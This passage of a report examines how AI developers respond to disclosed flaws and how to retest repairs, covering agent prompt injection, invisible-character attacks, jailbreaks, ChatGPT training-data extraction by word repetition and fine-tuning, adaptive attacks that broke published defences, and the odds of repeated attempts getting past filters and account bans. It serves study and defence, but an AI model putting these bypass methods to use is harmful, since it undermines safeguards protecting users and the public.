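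The security company Aurascape reports that OpenAI confirmed a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode the day it learned of the problem and patched it within two weeks. SecurityWeek reports that AgentForger, a flaw that let an attacker set up a hidden agent with access to a victim's connected accounts, took four days to fix in June 2026.

For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers told 67 vendors of email agents about prompt injection flaws in their products. All four vendors that make toolkits for building agents acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 that make finished applications did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers. None of those vulnerabilities had a fix when the paper appeared, so the researchers withheld the numbers to avoid pointing attackers to the affected products.

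### The same trick in code and in language models

Nicholas Boucher, who worked at the University of Cambridge, reported two closely related flaws in the same period, which makes them natural to compare. Both exploit differences between what people see on a screen and the codes a computer reads. Some characters are invisible, some look identical to others, and some change the order in which text appears. Boucher and his colleagues used such characters to make translation systems produce wrong translations and to get abusive text past filters.

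The second attack, Trojan Source, used the same kind of trick to make program code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer did something else. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, reports that a 99-day disclosure ending on 1 November 2021 led to patches for dozens of compilers (programs that turn code into working software), code editors and code-hosting sites. But more than two years after he told companies about the flaw in language models, he found "virtually no changes". The exception was Google, whose translation model now resisted invisible and lookalike characters but not those that reorder text.

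Microsoft repaired its code editor, Visual Studio Code, and its subsidiary GitHub repaired its website, so a lack of engineering skill was evidently not the obstacle to repairing Microsoft's translation service, which the researchers had also fooled. Google was the only company Boucher found to have changed a language model.

Boucher gives several reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money, and data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than systems programmers are. The press also paid more attention to Trojan Source. He thinks security and language teams, even within one company, each expected the other to deal with the problem.

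A developer can also repair the flaw without retraining, by stripping or replacing suspicious characters before the text reaches the model. This is ordinary programming, but some languages need a few of the invisible characters. A more thorough method converts the text to an image and reads it back. In the original experiments, this stopped most of the attacks but lowered a standard measure of translation quality by about 6%.

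Boucher's team also handled the two disclosures differently. For Trojan Source, it set a publication date, used bug bounties and CERT/CC, obtained CVE numbers and launched a website. Boucher noticed vendors paid more attention once the reports had CVE numbers. For the language models, the team only wrote to contacts at the companies, because it assumed bounty programmes would not accept the flaw. Weaker pressure on those companies may therefore account for some of the gap between 99 days and two years.

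In 2025, the security company FireTail found a related flaw in Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, which would read text written in invisible characters. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove such text. Cybersecurity News reports that FireTail told Google on 18 September and received a "no action" response. Since three competing products already appeared to remove the characters, Google probably could have fixed the flaw.

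### Jailbreaks and other learned behaviour

Fire and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, found that many leading models were still vulnerable to a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. The researchers developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly every model they tried, and reported it through bounty programmes and direct contacts. Several companies never replied. Others said that jailbreaks were outside their bounty's scope and suggested another channel.

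The seven months matter more than the poor replies because developers could learn of the method from a public forum without a private report. Better reporting channels alone would therefore not have ensured a repair. Fire and colleagues do not name the companies or give a success rate for each model, so readers cannot tell whether some companies had made the original method harder to use.

Companies responded to a later jailbreak in similarly mixed ways. Rivasseau (2026) writes in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that OpenAI's support staff replied within days and passed the report on, Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback through its safety address, and Google did not answer.

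Other developers have rejected reports quickly or promised improvement in general terms. In December 2023, the Zero Day Initiative (2023) told OpenAI that users could get past ChatGPT's limits on describing people in pictures, and OpenAI ruled the flaw out of scope the same day. In its statement on the jailbreaks that affected eight chatbots, DeepSeek told CERT/CC that it would keep improving its model's protection. That is a reasonable aim, but nobody can check whether the company has met it.

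A developer can also take a report seriously without announcing a repair. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) shows how harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals when customers use a fine-tuning service to train a copy of the model on their own data. OpenAI learned of the flaw on 17 January 2025 and paid a bounty five weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they understood the problem and allowed publication. They did not mention a repair in their statements, so customers cannot tell whether the weakness remains.

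### How well the hypothesis holds

The hypothesis fits the reports that went to a single company. All six such reports about software led to a repair, which took between one business day and five months. For flaws in learned behaviour, the record contains one partial repair, one new classifier and several cases with no announced change. Developers also changed an interface to fix a flaw that let outsiders steal part of a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that the researchers made sure protections were in place before they published.

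Reports that went to many companies fit this pattern less well. Fixing the caching flaw or Whisper Leak required no retraining, yet some companies left each flaw unfixed. The makers of email agents had repaired nothing by the time of publication. Even some makers of programming tools rejected Boucher's reports. Oracle closed his report about Java as "Not a Bug" and said that code review tools should catch the trick. The makers of an AI model and of the application around it can similarly treat a prompt injection as each other's responsibility.

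One exception in the other direction is Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak, which was faster than Microsoft's response to EchoLeak even though the jailbreak concerned learned behaviour. Anthropic added a filter, as the hypothesis predicts, but it did so while the government was keeping the company's best models off the market. Most people who report a jailbreak can't put that kind of pressure on a developer.

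For repair, where a flaw arises therefore seems to matter less than whether someone can block its effects without changing the model, and whether the company has a strong reason to do so. EchoLeak began with a model that followed instructions in a stranger's email, but Microsoft could close the routes by which data escaped, and its business customers had a lot to lose. A jailbreak that draws out information about pathogens has no such route to close, and the victims may not be customers. The text-encoding flaw could be fixed in software, but no team took responsibility for it. This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases, but it accounts for the exceptions better than simply dividing flaws into software flaws and model flaws.

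### Comparison with ordinary software

Project Zero found that, within 90 days, vendors repaired 85% of the software vulnerabilities it had reported. OpenAI's repairs to its agents would all have met a 90-day deadline, most of them easily. Microsoft's two Copilot repairs would have missed it by about two months. Repairs to the software around a model therefore seem to take roughly as long as other software repairs.

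Even this rough comparison is impossible for jailbreaks and similar flaws, because nobody publishes a list for model behaviour equivalent to Project Zero's. Project Zero can calculate a percentage because it records every report, applies the same deadline to each and counts the flaws that vendors leave open.

The closest substitutes are studies that notified many companies about one flaw. They give rates of at least 63% for caching, 14% or 36% for Whisper Leak and zero for the email agents. All three are below Project Zero's figure, but they measure something different. They track a single flaw across companies that include small ones, while Project Zero mostly deals with large vendors that have handled its reports for years.

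### What the published record leaves out

The fastest repairs in the table come from single reports, and the people who describe them usually have a reason to. OpenAI itself described the one-day repair, and Aurascape announced its finding in a press release that praised OpenAI's response. A company whose report led to no repair may have less to advertise, while academics often publish because a developer ignored them. Quick software repairs and neglected jailbreaks may therefore both be more prominent in public than in developers' own records.

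Secrecy agreements in private bounties keep other cases from the public, even after the flaw is repaired. Anthropic's contests, for example, have turned up several universal jailbreaks, but the company has not said how long it took to block each one. If it blocked them all within a week, its secrecy terms keep the public from knowing how quickly it acted.

Some flaws never enter the record because nobody reports them to the developer. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes tests that produced jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No developer was told before publication, and the stated reason was that the methods were already well known. However, the Ben-Gurion researchers found that a known method can still work on a new model, and a developer cannot start counting the days to a repair until someone reports the flaw.

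Public registers seldom show when a flaw was repaired. A 0DIN (2025) entry on a jailbreak of GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 2 gives a disclosure date of 19 March 2025 and a publication date of 14 November, 240 days later. Neither date shows when, or whether, any of the three developers repaired the flaw.

No major developer appears to publish how long it takes to repair flaws in its models' behaviour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to release a time-to-fix figure for each model, which would give attackers few useful details.

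A developer's average time to repair could easily mislead. Suppose a developer receives ten reports, repairs six in 30 days each and leaves four open for a year. If it counts only finished repairs, its average is 30 days, even though 40% of the flaws remain. A developer could also count a flaw as repaired once it adds a first filter. By that measure, Microsoft repaired EchoLeak in April 2025, a month before it found that the repair was incomplete.

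A better statistic would be the share of flaws repaired within 90 days, counting every valid report that is at least 90 days old. The developer could count blocked strings, new classifiers and changes to the model separately, and list the reports it declined. For serious flaws, it could also give the dates of the report and of the first and latest measures. Developers already need most of this information to manage their own repairs.

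## Testing whether a repair holds

A developer's record of repaired flaws is only as reliable as the tests it ran before calling them repaired. Microsoft's first attempt to stop EchoLeak, for example, was incomplete. A shallow repair stops the reported prompt or method without removing the weakness that made it work, as a deep repair would. Someone who only reruns the original prompt cannot tell which kind of repair was made.

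### A procedure for retesting

| Test | What to do | What a bad result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt | Run it at least as often as in the report | The repair is missing or has only made the flaw rarer |
| Rewordings | Change the wording, language or layout but keep the method | The repair recognises one particular text |
| Other harmful requests | Use the same method to ask for something else | The repair blocks a topic, and the method still works |
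| Other routes and older versions | Repeat through the app, the programming interface and other companies' products | The repair protects only some users |
| The next model | Repeat the earlier tests when it comes out | The repair did not carry over |
| Legitimate requests | Compare refusals before and after the repair | Honest users are paying for the repair |

Suppose the maker of the email assistant says it has repaired the flaw. The researcher's message originally succeeded in 6 of 40 runs, so she sends it another 40 times, and it never works. If the true rate were still 15%, 40 failures in a row would happen less than once in 600 such tests, so something has almost certainly changed. By Wilson's method, though, 40 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 9%. She would need about 380 clean runs to bring the upper limit below 1%. She should also check that the assistant still summarises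 the message, because an assistant that returned an error every time would also pass this test.

For the second test, she should write new rewordings, since the maker may have trained a filter on the ones in her report. For the third, she could hide an instruction to delete a calendar entry. If the assistant obeys, the maker has protected attachments but strangers can still hijack the assistant.

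The biology student should leave the third test to the developer or its specialists, to avoid producing more dangerous instructions.

The fourth test matters because one model may be available through several products, each with its own filters. A developer can fix a flaw on its own chat website but leave it open to anyone who reaches the model through another company's service. The test also covers older versions that customers can still choose.

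The last test needs a baseline, so a finder should save the assistant's responses to some legitimate requests, including many close to the blocked subject, when she first reports the flaw. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's traffic concerns microbiology, and a repair raises refusals of those requests from 5% to 25%. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but microbiologists lose about a fifth of the answers they used to get.

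### How ChatGPT came to recite its training data

A 2023 case shows why the later tests are necessary. Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include private details. Developers then train the models further to hold conversations and follow rules, and this second stage seemed to have stopped ChatGPT from reciting what it had memorised.

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr was working on a different attack when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt repeated one word many times. When asked to repeat a word forever, the model did so several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text, a behaviour his team called "divergence". Most of that text was nonsense, but some came word for word from the model's training data. According to the team's web article, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they did not understand what they had found until 31 July, when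 they matched some of the output to a public dataset.

OpenAI does not publish its training data. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore assembled nine terabytes of text from the internet and searched it for ChatGPT's output. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. This method misses any training data that was not in their collection, so their count is a minimum.

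Researchers spent $200 in fees to extract more than 10,000 different memorised passages from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters. The attack made the model emit training data about 150 times as often as earlier attacks did. An automated search found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5%.

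The model would have seemed safe under earlier tests. When the team used the standard method of prompting with random snippets of web text, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output was memorised, far less than for other models they tried. The second stage of training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. It also sent drafts to the makers of the open models in the study. Other people had already posted about the odd behaviour in early August, without realising that the output was training data.

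### What OpenAI blocked, and what still worked

Around the time of publication, OpenAI began rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes an attempt to replicate the attack, but ChatGPT refused the request, so the repair passed the first test.

The team had already warned in its web article that such a filter would be "just a patch to the exploit, not a fix for the vulnerability". An exploit is a particular attack, and a vulnerability is the weakness it uses. A website open to SQL injection could reject any input containing one dangerous database command, but attackers would find others. In ChatGPT's case, the repeated word exploited a model that had memorised a great deal of text and could stop behaving like a chatbot.

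The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that the attack still worked on a version of GPT-3.5 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. This was one person's test, but it suggests that the filter did not cover every route to the model.

In January 2024, security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox got past the filter by repeating two-token phrases instead of single tokens. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 then reproduced the documentation of a programming tool. The matching passages were 11 to 43 tokens long, below the original team's 50-token minimum, but four matches from one web page are hard to explain by chance. GPT-4, which the original study had not covered, also had the weakness and reproduced part of the Book of Genesis.

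Dropbox reported this on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking repeated phrases as well. OpenAI had asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing but agreed to 55. The second repair closed the gap that Dropbox had found, but it was another filter for repetition.

An attack without any repetition worked even better. Nasr, Rando and their co-authors spent about $3 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 1,000 examples to teach a copy of GPT-3.5 to continue a text instead of holding a conversation. With ordinary documents as examples, 10% of prompts produced memorised text, compared with 0.3% before fine-tuning. The figure rose to nearly 24% when the examples were passages extracted by the first attack, so data leaked before the first repair made a later attack stronger.

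The same method worked on GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has patched their original attack but that divergence remains a general problem. They also conclude that the fine-tuning attack would be hard to stop without significant changes to the service. They tried the repeated-word approach on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out after they had published. The model diverged in 44% of attempts but reproduced text from only 23 documents.

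Two years later, in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted books by giving a model the opening words and repeatedly asking it to continue. In their best runs with the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered nearly 96% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. In most of their experiments with other books, they recovered 10% or less.

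They notified all four developers on 9 September 2025. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. This shows that the industry had not fixed the underlying vulnerability, memorisation. It does not mean that OpenAI's 2024 repair had failed, since the models and the attack were different.

OpenAI's filter was still worth having, though it would have been a mistake to record the flaw as fixed in November 2023. The filter took little time to build, and few customers need a chatbot to repeat a phrase thousands of times. A deeper repair would probably involve removing duplicates from the training data, since models are more likely to reproduce text that appears there often, but that would help only models trained afterwards.

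### Attackers who adapt

Published defences often fail in the same way as OpenAI's first filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually after tests with a fixed list of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs. In the new study, attackers could adapt to each defence.

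Its automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes some prompts, sees how the defended model responds, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. These attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence, which trained a model on known prompt injections, let through only 2% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers also tested four separate filters. Three let through over 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

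People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and together they beat every scenario. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios where the researchers could compare the two.

These results don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed against a commercial chatbot. The researchers assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, they gave their program the filter's confidence scores, which a sensible developer would hide. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also attacked most defences one at a time, although they report getting past combinations of filters too. Nasr and colleagues consider filters limited but still useful, because they stop less skilled attackers.

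A test of a repair should let the tester see each result and respond to it. A developer that tests only against a fixed list of rewordings will probably overestimate how well its repair holds.

### Combining public techniques

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's figure of tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks comes from FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, described in full in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code collections and online forums. They expected developers to have blocked well-known prompts, so they usually wrote new versions based on the same ideas instead of copying the prompts exactly. The study is therefore close to a rewording test of publicly known techniques.

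The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. The researchers called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
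|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The researchers also tested an earlier model, Grok 4.3, which makes this a rare public example of the next-model test. Ten of the chosen combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, so a developer that retested only biology would have reported a complete success.

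The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that developers can block public techniques in combination as well as one by one. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had zeros. But zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with almost 0.4% of the possible combinations working, which would be nearly 400,000. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, the kind that broke the 12 published defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks in models from every leading developer.

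Timm and colleagues used software to mark the answers and compared its marks with human judgement on 600 examples. The software reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the cases where people saw none, but it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people identified. Their jailbreak counts are therefore more likely too low than too high. Anyone who checks a repair with an automatic marker should read a sample of the attempts it scored as blocked.

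### Blocking a whole class from one example

A repair made from a single report can block more than the reported attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that no safeguard will stop every jailbreak, so they propose that developers watch for new ones and block each kind quickly.

The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at a range of harmful requests. The researchers used these, along with harmless prompts, to retrain a filter that checks what users send to the main model. They tested the filter with three main models.

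New attacks of the same six kinds became more than 240 times less likely to succeed. The researchers also altered each kind in ways the filter had not seen, such as switching to a different code or adding misspellings. The success rate of these variants fell more than 15-fold. If attacks had originally worked 60% of the time, new attacks of the same kinds would work about 0.25% of the time and the altered variants about 4%.

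The researchers also tried a cruder repair, in which a language model wrote rules to block particular patterns of characters. The rules cut attack success more than 15-fold on the kinds of attack the model had been shown, but they worked much less well on the altered attacks. Someone who ran only the first test in the procedure could easily have mistaken this for a good repair.

Peng and colleagues also found that the retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Their test may somewhat understate the increase, because they drew the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of chatbot conversations. As they point out, the filter may partly have learned what those conversations look like. They don't report a separate test on legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, where a repair usually causes the most mistaken refusals.

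These results are compatible with those of *The Attacker Moves Second* because the altered attacks in the rapid response experiment were fixed in advance. Nobody studied the new filter to find a way around it. A quick repair can stop people who copy a known jailbreak or make small changes to it. A determined attacker may still get through, and the developer then has to notice the attack and retrain the filter again. Whether this works depends on how long each new attack takes to develop compared with how long the developer takes to block it.

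The effort needed to break the best safeguards seems to be rising. In Anthropic's bounties, the average time to find a universal jailbreak rose from 27 hours for one safeguard to 100 hours for its successor, though the second figure comes from a single jailbreak. But the gap between companies is larger. Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold among the models they tested, and the newer Grok was no harder to break overall than the older one. Safeguards improve when a developer invests in them, and improve little with time alone.

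### What a 99% success rate means

Even with Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its Fable 5 repair, the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, as it did with the email flaw. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A filter that stops 99.9% lowers the chance in 100 attempts to about 10%, but it rises to 63% in 1,000 attempts.

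Software makes it easy to try many times. Ahmed and colleagues used a program that randomly changed the spelling and layout of a request until one version got the model to begin reciting Harry Potter. This took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 figure is roughly what one would expect if its safeguards stopped 99.98% of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A filter that recognises a method may block it every time. Suppose 90% of methods never work and the other 10% work on one attempt in ten. The filter still stops 99% of attempts on average, but an attacker who tries one randomly chosen method 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because the chosen method will probably never work.

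Attackers also improve with practice. If the chance of success is 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and experience raises it to 2% for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 78%. After the first success, the attacker's odds improve further, because a prompt that has worked once will often work again. The attacker can also share the prompt with other people, who can use it without any practice.

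Developers can limit an attacker's attempts by monitoring accounts and banning them. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the developer closes an account after 10 blocked attempts. An attacker with one account then has less than a 10% chance of getting through, but one with 10 accounts gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance. Bans therefore help most when new accounts are expensive or the developer can tell when one person controls several accounts. Thousands of nearly identical requests from one customer should be easy to notice.

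A strict limit would also catch innocent people. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, a customer who sends 2,000 of them will be blocked about 10 times. The developer should look at the share of an account's requests that are blocked, and have a person review the account before closing it.

Bans are less effective when the developer cannot see individual users. The email assistant's maker may send all its customers' requests through one account with the model's developer, and the developer can hardly close that account because of one attacker. Attackers can also practise unobserved on a downloaded model, then try only their best prompts on the real target.

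Monitoring can limit the damage even after an attack succeeds. If the maker of the email assistant discovers a malicious message within an hour, it can block the message before most users receive it. But if a developer discovers a biological jailbreak an hour after it succeeds, it may be too late, because the attacker already has the instructions. For that kind of flaw, a developer has more reason to prevent the first successful attack, even if that means refusing more legitimate questions.

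A developer that publishes a success rate for a repair should say what it counted. Blocking 99% of exact repeats of the original attack is a much weaker result than blocking 99% of new attempts by skilled people who know how the filter works. The developer should also report the number of attempts, the products and versions it tested, and the change in how often legitimate requests are refused.
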